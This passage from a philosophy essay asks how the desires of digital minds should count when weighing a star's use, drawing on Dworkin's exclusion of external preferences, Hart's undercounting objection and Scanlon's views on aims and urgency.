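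Chang does exclude external preferences, and he explains why giving them less weight wouldn't be enough. However little weight we give a majority's hatred of a minority, a large enough majority will still outweigh its victims. The same arithmetic applies to digital minds. If we gave their desires about the star a tenth of the normal weight, the million minds would lose only 200,000 and the people could use the star. But three million minds would lose 600,000, and the people would have to leave it alone.

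A reader of the 1976 essay objected that charity and welfare programmes also depend on external preferences. Dworkin answered in The New York Review of Books that there is nothing wrong with having such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He argued that a programme's popularity doesn't make it more just. We can defend a welfare programme by how well it satisfies people's personal preferences, or by arguing directly that it is fair. Similarly, if the star is beautiful or scientifically important, we can argue for saving it on those grounds, and the argument is just as good if only one mind agrees with it.

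This would suit many campaigners, who want others to save a forest for the forest's sake and not as a favour to them. Excluding desires about the world also leaves out only a small part of what most people care about. But it leaves out almost everything Charles cares about, and a mind that cares only about the star would have no desires left to consider. Hart's complaint about undercounting is hardest to answer in such cases.

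### Helping with aims that aren't about welfare

Scanlon offers a reason to consider these minds even if their welfare isn't at stake. In *The Status of Well-Being*, he argues that welfare matters less than philosophers often assume, because people mostly care about their aims and not about how achieving them would affect their welfare. A person's friends can therefore have reasons to help with her aims that don't depend on her welfare either. If a friend asks you to help protect a forest, you needn't first work out whether saving it would make her better off.

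A Success Theorist could apply this to the mind that watched over the star. Using the star may not harm the mind, but we would still be destroying what it lived for, and it could reasonably ask us for a justification. The mind would then still have the complaint that the scope restriction seemed to remove.

We also shouldn't measure such a complaint by the strength of the desire behind it. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He may want the monument more than food, but his claim to our help in building it is weaker than his claim would be if he needed food. Likewise, the mind's devotion to the star might be a good reason to leave the star alone if people wanted its energy for luxuries, but not if they needed that energy to stay alive.
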